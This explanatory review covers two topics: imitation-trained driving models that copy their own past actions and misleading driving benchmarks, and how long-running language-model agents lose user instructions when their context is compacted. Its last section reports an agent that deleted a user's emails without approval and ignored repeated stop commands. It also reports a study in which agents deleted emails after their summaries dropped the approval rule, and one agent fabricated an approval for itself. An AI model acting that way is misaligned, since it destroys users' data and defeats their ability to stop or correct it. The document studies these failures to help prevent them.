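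The benefit for driving is less certain. The average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres. In 600 samples where a hidden road user came close to the planned path, the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these are percentages, as in the main results, the higher rate is about one collision in 600 samples, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The model was also tested only on recorded drives, where its plans did not control the car.

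Because the researchers filled in the missing positions by assuming fairly smooth motion, the test favours models that make the same assumption. It does not cover a cyclist who stops or turns while hidden. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that a remembered position can become outdated when someone is out of sight for a long time, so the car may react to a person who is no longer there.

### How much past frames add

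Past frames also improve the detection of objects that are still in view. *Foundation4D* (2026) gave the same trained camera model video clips of different lengths. Detection is again mAP, here as a percentage, and the tracking score also reflects whether the model keeps the identity of each object consistent:

| Length of video (seconds) | Detection | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
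| 0.20 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| 0.47 | 42.1 | 40.5 |
| 1.00 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| 2.07 | 47.0 | 43.6 |

Each doubling of the number of frames raised detection by two to three points, with no sign of levelling off in clips up to two seconds long. A model trained specifically for short clips might do better on them, so the table may overstate the value of longer clips.

Past frames cause trouble for cars that learn by imitating human drivers, and on motorways a longer history can also make detection worse. In *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception* (2025), one second of history gave 1.44% better detection than three seconds. The researchers think this is because fast vehicles move so far between frames that old data is harder to line up with new data, and some vehicles leave the monitored area.

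History also needs to be accurate. *ForeSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of forecasting road users' paths over the next six seconds, measuring the average distance between the true path and the closest of six forecasts. This error was 2.83 metres for a model that relied on tracks and 1.05 metres for one that used only the current detections. The first model had been trained on clean, hand-labelled tracks and performed poorly with the errors in real ones, so the comparison reflects its training as well as its use of history.

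ForeSight carries detections and forecasts forward over four frames without committing to a single track for each object. This reduced the forecasting error to 0.735 metres and raised detection accuracy from 0.361 with a single frame to 0.463.

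## Why past frames can make a driver trained by imitation worse

Past frames help a car to detect and track other road users, but they can make its driving worse if it learned to drive from recordings. The usual method is **imitation learning**, in which a network learns to reproduce what a human driver did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, each training example pairs a recorded history $h_t$ with the driver's next action $a_t$, such as pressing the brake. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make its average error over $N$ examples as small as possible:

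$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl(\pi(h_t)-a_t\bigr)^2 .$$

Researchers can test a network trained by imitation in two ways. In a recorded (or open-loop) test, the network predicts what the driver did in recordings it has not seen, and its predictions have no effect on the car. In a driven (or closed-loop) test, the network controls the car, usually in a simulator, so each action affects what it observes next. Many researchers have found that past frames improve a network's score on recordings but make it drive worse.

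### A hundred frames at a red light

Suppose a recording has 100 frames. The driver is already waiting at a red light and holds the brake for the first 60 frames. Then the light turns green, and the driver accelerates for the other 40. A network that always repeats the previous action is right in 99 frames and wrong only in frame 61, when the driver responds to the green light.

If a network that copies the previous action is wrong in 1% of frames, and one that responds to the traffic light misjudges it at random in 3%, training favours the copying network. When the networks drive, however, the copying network starts with the brake on, repeats that action and never moves. The other network moves off almost as soon as the light changes, and most of its mistakes last a single frame.

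Testing the network on more recordings of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the previous action in a recording is always the human driver's and is almost always still correct. When the network drives during a test, the previous action is its own, so it repeats its mistakes.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough condition for when this happens. Training favors copying the previous action if the share of frames in which the action changes unpredictably is smaller than the error of the best driver the network could otherwise learn. Here the action changes unpredictably in 1% of frames, and that driver's error is 3%.

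A network can copy the previous action without receiving it as an input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the network can infer the action from the last two frames, which show how the car has moved.

### How researchers traced the problem

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of human driving, and its input included the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. They warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car has already been slowing down. When that network is driving, nothing would make the car start to slow down, so it would never stop.

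de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, treat this as a mistake about cause and effect. They imagine a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network could predict braking well from that light, although the light is an effect of braking and the cause is, say, a pedestrian ahead. **Causal confusion** occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions in the recordings but does not cause them.

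To test this, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action on the screen in several video games and trained identical networks with and without it. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but scored less when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than the one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6.

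*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal explanation and attributes the failures to feedback. In its account, a car that begins to brake keeps braking because its own actions lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If a misleading input causes the failures, designers should find it and remove it, but if feedback does, they can keep the input and correct for the difference between the recorded situations and those the car gets itself into.

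Even a snapshot can contain enough information about the past to cause the problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network on single images and the car's current speed in the CARLA driving simulator. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It often stopped and never restarted, which they call the inertia problem.

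More training data could make the problem worse. In an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather, the network completed 91% of trips after training on 10 hours of driving, but only 55% after training on 100 hours. The share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. The extra hours all came from one town, so they added many more frames of waiting but few new situations. But when the weather was familiar in the same unfamiliar town, timeouts fell from 13% to 8%.

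Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as free space ahead. Some cars still stalled, but with 10 hours of data, the change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in the empty town and from 54% to only 56% in moderate traffic.

In 2020, Wen and colleagues measured how much imitators copied their own past actions in six simulated robots. They trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. In every case, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. One walking robot fell over because its knee kept repeating the same movement. Yet adding a second frame improved the score in five of the six tasks, so an imitator can be copying even when history helps it. The walking robot's reward rose from 363 to 592, though the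 expert earned 2,428.

### Remedies and what they give up

Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in a random half of the training examples, so that the network had to predict the driver's actions from other inputs. In simulation, the final network responded correctly in 20 scenarios with a stop sign and 20 without. But every version they tested used this method, so the results do not show how much it helped. The method also withholds useful information in half of the examples, and the network can still use past positions as a shortcut in the other half.

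De Haan and colleagues instead look for the inputs that mislead the network. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert about cases where different subsets lead to different actions. A set of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs, and an image has far more than 30.

The 2020 method of Wen and colleagues removes information about the previous action from the network's internal summary of the history. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from that summary, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Because the previous and next actions are usually the same, removing all information about the previous action would also remove what the first network needs to predict the next one. The second network therefore receives the next action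 as well, so the first has to remove only the information that the previous action adds to the next one. At the red light, this matters only in frame 61, where the summary should not show that the driver was braking a moment ago.

In a simulated hopping robot, the full method raised the reward from 293 to 1,086, while the expert earned 1,780. Compared with ordinary imitation, a version that used only the competing networks made about ten times the error in predicting the expert's recorded actions but earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement from the method with image inputs.

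A simpler remedy is to give more weight to the moments of change. In their 2021 study, Wen and colleagues first train a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. The frames where it fails are likely to be the ones where the driver responded to something, so they count for more when the driving network learns. If frame 61 has weight $W$ and every other frame has weight 1, the copying network's error is

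$$\frac{W}{99+W}.$$

The network that uses the light still has an expected error of 3%, so copying loses its advantage once $W$ exceeds about 3. But if the weights are too large, the network learns ordinary driving poorly, and some of the trained cars failed to stay in their lane. The method could also put heavy weight on recording errors, because they are hard to predict as well.

Designers can also use a method called DAgger, in which the network drives, an expert labels each situation with the action it should have taken, and the network trains on those labels. If the car sits at a green light, the expert's label is "go" although the car was braking, so copying the previous action no longer fits the data. The method requires an expert who can label many situations, and letting a half-trained network drive on real roads is dangerous.

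Wen and colleagues compared most of these remedies in driven tests in CARLA, in dense traffic. The table shows the percentage of trips completed, averaged over three trained networks:

| Training | Car receives its speed | Car does not |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Past frames, no remedy | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Past frames hidden at random | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| Previous action removed from the summary | 35.7 | 27.4 |
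| Expert labels (DAgger) | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| Moments of change weighted | 43.4 | 36.8 |

With past frames, the car did about 10 points worse when it was already given its speed, and about 16 points better when it was not. Even with the best remedy, the car with past frames only matched the single-frame car that was given its speed. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed was most of what past frames could add in this test, because CARLA's recordings came largely from light traffic. Hiding past frames at random barely helped, perhaps because it also hid other road users' movements, whereas Bansal and colleagues hid only the car's own.

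DAgger's weak result is surprising because the expert had labelled 120,000 situations for it. The car trained with DAgger drove faster than the one trained with weighting (18.5 against 14.9 km/h) but had more collisions (60 against 43).

### When recordings reward the wrong driver

A test on recorded driving can rank drivers in the wrong order. Bansal and colleagues' basic network predicted 10,000 recorded examples more accurately than their final network did. But when the networks drove, the basic one hit a parked car in about half of the scenarios, compared with 10% for the final one.

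Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, show how far a car can get on a recorded test without looking at the road. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives the car's speed, acceleration, turning information and a navigation command, but no images. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based models, on the nuScenes recordings. The error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds:

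| Planner | Error (m) | Plans that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 1.9% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 1.6% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 3.8% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 2.5% |

Ego-MLP has the smallest error of the six, partly because 73.9% of the recordings show a car driving straight ahead. It scores worse on a measure that depends on where the road is. Li and colleagues also tested the version of VAD that receives the car's motion as well as camera images. Blanking out every camera raised its error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, while halving the reported speed raised it to 3.19 metres. The small effect of blanking the cameras is more worrying, because any sensible planner would respond to a change in speed.

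Newer tests are designed to prevent this shortcut. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), the NAVSIM benchmark removes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed constant, and scores each plan in a short simulation. But as *LaWanle* (2026) notes, the model never receives a view that results from its own plan, so NAVSIM cannot show a car getting stuck by repeating its own actions.

In Bench2Drive, the model being tested drives a car in the CARLA simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes the main score as the percentage of each route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. AD-MLP, a network that uses no camera input, did well on nuScenes but fails on Bench2Drive.

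Tests in which the model drives the car can still mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a car that ignored its sensors, held a speed of 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point on its route. It scored 48.6 on ten Bench2Drive routes, close to UniAD's 53.4 and VAD's 52.4. The test's own controller often overrode a model's steering to steer towards the route. When the researchers turned this off, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. The benchmark's comfort score also mostly measured how long a car stood still, so the models that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable.

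### Whether current models still have the problem

The clearest recent evidence comes from tests in which planners drive in nuPlan, which simulates city traffic from recordings and gives the planner everyone's position instead of camera images. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Diffusion Planner, a recent model trained by imitation, loses nearly 10 percentage points when it also receives information about the car's own motion. The paper's own planner improves with such information.

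The training probably explains the difference. Canevaro and colleagues let their network drive in a simulator and reward it at each step for staying close to the human driver's recorded position and speed. If the network brakes when the human drove on, it falls behind and loses reward. In tests where other cars react, the same network scored 32 after behavioural cloning and 87 after this training. But during training the other cars replay their recorded movements, and each run ends if the network strays too far from the human's path. The network therefore gets no practice at recovering from large errors or driving among cars that respond to it.

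For models that drive from camera images, the evidence is less direct. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) finds a large gap between how current planners perform on recorded data and how they perform when driving, but copying is only one possible cause. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the problem to causal confusion, and trains its model partly on what the car perceives so that it relies less on the human's path. The model scored 78 on Bench2Drive, ahead of earlier methods, with a success rate of 49%.

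Other researchers alter a model's inputs to see what its plans depend on. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) did this with two models that write out their reasoning before they drive. Replacing that reasoning with instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate barely changed the planned path as long as the model had either its images or the car's past motion. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that a planner that responds strongly to speed and weakly to images may have failed to detect a hazard, or may have detected one without connecting it to braking.

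In one example from *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), a model slowed for a stationary car while driving with camera images but kept moving towards the car without them, so vision did affect its driving, at least in that scenario. To measure how much copying remains, researchers would need to train the same camera-based model with and without past frames and let both versions drive.

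## How long-running language-model agents shorten their history

The driving models in the last two sections use a few seconds of past frames, whereas a language-model agent may work on one task for hours. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains why such an agent's history keeps growing. At each step of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model either answers the user or calls a tool, for example to run a command or open a file. The software adds each call and its result to the text that it feeds back to the model. Everything from earlier turns stays in that text when the user replies.

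Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window has to hold the model's own reasoning and output as well as its input. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 400,000 tokens after 200 steps and a million after 500. Each step resends everything before it, so by step 500 the model has received about 250 million tokens in total. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation, but only if the beginning of the text is unchanged. Editing old text therefore costs money, so it makes sense to remove a lot at once.

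A larger context window only postpones the need to shorten the history. Newer Claude models accept a million tokens, but Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that responses get worse as a conversation grows. Developers therefore have a reason to shorten the history well before the window is full.

### What each method removes

Suppose an agent has been repairing a program for 300 steps. At the start, the user told it not to touch the database code. At step 20 it tried to upgrade a library, and the upgrade failed. At step 60, 40 tests were failing, and now 12 are. In this invented example, the five common ways of shortening the record have different effects:

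| Method | The user's instruction | The failed upgrade | The earlier 40 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the oldest turns | Lost, unless the software protects the first message | Lost | Lost |
| Clear old tool results | Kept | Command kept, error message lost | Lost |
| Discard old reasoning | Kept | Kept, without the agent's private reasoning about it | Kept |
| Summarise | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary |
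| Summarise and save the full record to disk | In the file, if the agent looks | In the file, if the agent looks | In the file, if the agent looks |

**Cutting off old turns** is the simplest method. OpenAI offers a setting that drops the earliest items when a conversation becomes too long. By default, the request fails instead. *Compaction*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a milder version that keeps the original instructions and, by default, 80% of the later messages.

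Cutting older history can sharply reduce an agent's success rate. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 168 tasks in simulated apps. With its full history, the agent completed 84% of the tasks and took 12 steps on average. When it kept only the most recent part, it completed 53% and averaged 30 steps. Success on the easy tasks hardly changed, but on the hard ones it fell from 70% to 19%. The full histories peaked at only about 12,500 tokens on average, so the researchers had to set an artificially small limit. The result may not carry over to agents that keep hundreds of thousands of recent tokens.

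**Clearing old tool results** removes what usually takes up the most space. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that starts at 100,000 tokens by default. It keeps the three most recent results and replaces older ones with a note that they were removed. The agent can still see which commands it ran. Anthropic reported in 2025 that clearing improved performance on its internal test of search tasks by 29%, and by 39% when the agent could also write notes to files. Search suits this method because an agent can usually fetch a page again. But rerunning the tests in the example would show the current 12 failures but not the earlier 40, so the agent would no longer know that it was making progress.

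**Discarding reasoning** removes the private reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which inputs and outputs carry over from step to step but reasoning does not. It advises developers to keep the reasoning while the model is still using tools to answer the same message. OpenAI's more recent documentation says some models can now use reasoning from all earlier turns. Anthropic's default also depends on the model, and some models keep all their reasoning. Without the reasoning, an agent can see what it did but may not know why it rejected the alternatives.

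**Summarising** is the most common form of compaction, and the model doing the task usually writes the summary. Under one of Anthropic's standard prompts, the model records the task and its constraints, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. In Anthropic's example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000. The company advises against this method for tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact values of many variables. Its newer service can keep the most recent turns word for word.

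OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item, sometimes alongside messages kept from the original conversation. Developers cannot read the encrypted item, so they cannot directly check whether it still contains a particular instruction.

**Saving the full record to disk** preserves the whole history, but the agent still acts on the short version. It won't search the record unless it realises that something is missing. An agent that has forgotten the instruction about the database has no particular reason to look for it there.

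### What summaries add

A summary can also introduce errors. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from a widely used agent program and checked each entry against the tool results and the previous summary. They found no source for up to 18% of the entries overall, and for up to 68% of those under "open TODOs". In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending the friend "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found.

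In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in its summary. Tool results supported only four of those 29 entries. This doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded with its full history, since agents with full histories also fail. But removing unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across two benchmarks and two models.

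### Effects on task performance

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, compared ways of shortening history on tasks that take hours. They used the same agent software throughout, with four models and three benchmarks:

- In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. They used three of its 20 papers.
- In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. They used two file managers.
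- In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. They used two models and three target tests.

In the standard setup, the model summarises its work when the text reaches a threshold, and the summary replaces the whole history, including the original task description. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history an average of 28 times per run, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer compactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely reached even the lowest threshold, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

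The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 or more, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat, and all the models' PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

The number of compactions does not fully explain the difference between the models. GPT-5.4 performed no worse even after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and reorient faster afterwards. Models built for longer windows may also have been trained more on continuing from a summary.

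For the two models with million-token windows, the thresholds ranged only from 16% to 38% of the window. The experiment therefore shows that compacting early is not much worse for these models than compacting somewhat later. It does not compare compaction with letting the window nearly fill.

Salle and colleagues also compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. The table shows the PaperBench scores they give, where "similar" means no clear difference from the standard summary:

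| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard summary | (baseline) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Summary, with old tool results cleared | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Summary, with full record saved to disk | Similar | Similar | 0.24 |
| Summary written without older reasoning | Similar | 0.43 | Similar |
| Summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

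No method clearly beat the standard summary on any benchmark. Methods that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points but did not lower others, so a developer cannot assume that a method tested on one model will suit another. Claude Opus 4.6 may have performed adequately with the smaller model's summaries because Anthropic makes both models.

GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when it could look up its full record, which is harder to explain. Each score in the table is based on about six runs, two for each of three papers, so chance may have played a part. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission.

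### Which instructions the summaries lose

Compaction can make an agent lose its instructions without lowering its score. To prevent cheating, ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program or using the internet, and requires it to write its own implementation. These rules appear once, in the task description, so after the first compaction the agent has them only if the summary includes them.

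Salle and colleagues had a language model check each summary for the three rules. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. One researcher checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the model. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably slightly higher.

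Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference may explain part of the rise in omissions over a run, because the GPT models compacted more often and so probably wrote most of the late summaries.

For evidence from ordinary use, Salle and colleagues turned to SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They extracted 269 user constraints from 44 sessions and checked whether each survived the next compaction. Overall, 81% did, or about 75% according to a second model that repeated the check. The losses depended heavily on the type of constraint:

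| Type of constraint | Example | Lost in one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under this condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Limit on scope | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

Only 39 of the constraints were process instructions, so that rate is imprecise, but results from the second model showed the same broad pattern. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, such as what to build next, and it can continue without a record of what it must not do. The next section covers whether agents then do forbidden things.

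### Ten summaries in a row

Each new summary draws on the previous one and the work since then, not on the original conversation. As with any running summary, an instruction that one version drops is usually gone for good, so losses accumulate. If an instruction has the same chance $q$ of surviving each compaction, and each compaction is independent of the others, its chance of surviving $n$ of them is

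$$S_n = q^n.$$

With the survival rates from SWE-chat, ten rounds would give:

| Type of constraint | Survives one round | Survives ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 81% | 12% |
| Feature requirements | 94% | 53% |
| Process instructions | 64% | 1% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the rounds are not independent. If one summary presents an instruction prominently, the next summary is likely to keep it. Some instructions are also more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of them have a 99% chance of surviving each round and the other half have a 63% chance. The average after one round is still 81%, but after ten rounds 46% survive, compared with 12% if every instruction had an 81% chance each round.

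In the ProgramBench results, losses compounded much more slowly than the formula predicts. After the first compaction, 69% of the rules remained. After the tenth, about 36% remained, whereas the formula would leave fewer than 3%. An instruction could also fade in a way the formula doesn't account for, if each summary words it a little more vaguely until one leaves it out.

### What an agent can recover from its files

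Scores on long tasks barely move even though summaries lose so much, and Salle and colleagues attribute this to the work that remains on disk. In all three benchmarks, the goal stays the same throughout and the agent saves its work in files. After a compaction, it can open the half-finished program and see what it has built and what is missing. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically reloads up to five recently changed files after each compaction. But a user's request to pause for review is not recorded in the code, so an agent that loses it cannot recover it by reading files.

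The results fit this explanation. On ProgramBench, where almost everything the agent needs is in its files, even GPT-5.3-Codex did equally well at every threshold. But Salle and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for instance by removing the files after a compaction. The SWE-chat figures measure what summaries leave out but not what agents later recover. Feature requirements survive mostly because summaries include them, whether or not the agent could have worked them out from the code.

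Compaction does far worse when the answer depends on nearly all of the input and the agent cannot go back to it. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent built on GPT-5 that summarised as it read scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every line of the input matters. A summary can carry forward the few facts that answer a search question, but not everything needed to find, say, every pair of customers with matching complaints among thousands of messages, because any detail might matter once a later message arrives.

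Real sessions with users fall in between. Most of the work is in files, but the user may add or change instructions at any point, and often the conversation is the only record of them.

### Repeating what already failed

An agent that loses the record of a failed attempt might try the same thing again. There is some evidence of this, mostly indirect. In Min and Chen's experiment, agents took an average of 12 steps with the full history, 19 with summaries and 30 with old turns cut off. The extra steps suggest that agents were redoing work, but the averages also include agents that were just lost. In Salle and colleagues' study, the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions spent most of their time rerunning the same tests and rereading files. But the repetition may have caused the compactions, because an agent stuck in a loop produces more text. The most direct evidence is Chittepu and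 colleagues' household agent, described earlier, which kept cleaning the same object once its state no longer showed that the object was clean.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested what happens when an agent's software deletes a failed tool call before the agent tries again. Agents repeated the exact call 2.6 times as often as when the failure stayed in the record, and they did not complete more tasks. The deletion restores the text that led to the mistake, so a model that always picks its most likely action makes the same mistake again. The effect may be weaker with compaction, which usually changes the rest of the text as well.

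Keeping the failed call in the history can also make an agent more likely to repeat it. When Gumaan gave models a choice of four actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the call and its error message entered the record. Most of the increase came from the call's text, which the models tended to copy, much as the driving networks copied their previous action. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) likewise argues that failed attempts left in the context raise the error rate of later ones, and it proves, within its mathematical model of retries, that clearing the context before retrying reduces the number of attempts an agent needs.

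The two papers disagree about clearing, but Gumaan found a remedy that avoids both problems. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase, and the models' most likely next action was never an exact repeat of that call. A good summary would have much the same effect, and Anthropic's standard prompt includes an instruction to list which approaches failed and why. But Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's leading agents, and larger models may be less prone to copying.

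## What happens when a summary drops an instruction

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, without her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can run commands on its owner's computer. Yue had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

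Her screenshot shows the agent searching the inbox and then announcing a "nuclear option" of moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except emails on its own keep list. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, but the agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

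Yue said that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to her. She was not sure it was complete. When someone suggested that the agent's saved instructions had told it to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed some. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three later messages telling it to stop.

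### The inbox task under controlled conditions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent had a mailbox of 460 emails, mostly from the public Enron collection, and tools to list, read and delete them. Its instructions were to suggest deletions and wait for approval before deleting anything. When the text passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarized it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

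The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 2 (8%). These rates are less precise than 100 independent sessions would give, because the sessions continue from 20 summaries, each followed by five different wordings of "keep going".

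When the scripted user restated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Both groups started from the same summaries and the same mailbox, so this comparison isolates the effect of the instruction better than comparing behavior before and after compaction, because the agent was also further into its task after compaction.

The 13 remaining failures had other causes. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summary may have contributed by changing the task as well as dropping the rule. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

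### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues measured **retention**, the share of standing instructions still present after compaction. They wrote 15 instructions and inserted them one at a time into long conversations. Some limited what the agent could do, such as sending no emails on the user's behalf. Others concerned private information, working methods, preferences or the format of replies. The conversations came from sessions with a tool-using agent, long research tasks and ordinary chats. A language model judged whether each summary still contained the instruction, and it agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both checked.

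Average retention was 17% across eight ways of shortening the text. Two of the eight don't write a summary at all. One keeps the last five turns and the other strips out less important words, and they retained almost nothing. Without them, the average is 23%. Results for five of the other six show how much it varied:

| Summariser | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Anthropic's | 2% | 1% | 3% |
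| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88% | 98% | 7% |

OpenClaw's prompt includes a section for constraints and preferences, which helped greatly in the first two settings but not in chats. GPT-5.4-mini did best even though its conversations were about twice as long as the others'.

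For any one summariser, retention fell as the conversation got longer. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer conversations had to lose more. The position of the instruction also mattered, as these results for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on tool-use sessions show:

| Where the user gave the instruction | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
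| Middle message | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues think an instruction is less likely to be kept the further it is from the request to write a summary, which comes at the end of the text. This would explain why halving the conversation helps early instructions most. It is bad for rules like Yue's, because users tend to state them at the start. Compacting sooner would shorten the distance, but the agent would compact more often and have more chances to lose the rule. Repeating an instruction also helped, though most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions.

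### Effective retention

An agent may follow an instruction that the summary has lost, simply because it would have behaved that way anyway. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues gave the model a request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the instruction, and measured how often it chose that one. **Effective retention** is the share of the instruction's possible influence on behaviour that survives compaction:

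$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{reminder}} - c_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{summary}}$ is the rate of obedient choices when the model works from the summary, $c_{\text{none}}$ is the rate when it has the full history but nobody ever gave the instruction, and $c_{\text{reminder}}$ is the rate when the instruction appears immediately after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt on tool-use sessions, the three rates were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

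$$\frac{58.5 - 46.1}{98.3 - 46.1} = 0.238.$$

The model obeyed in well over half the cases, but only about 24% of the instruction's possible effect remained.

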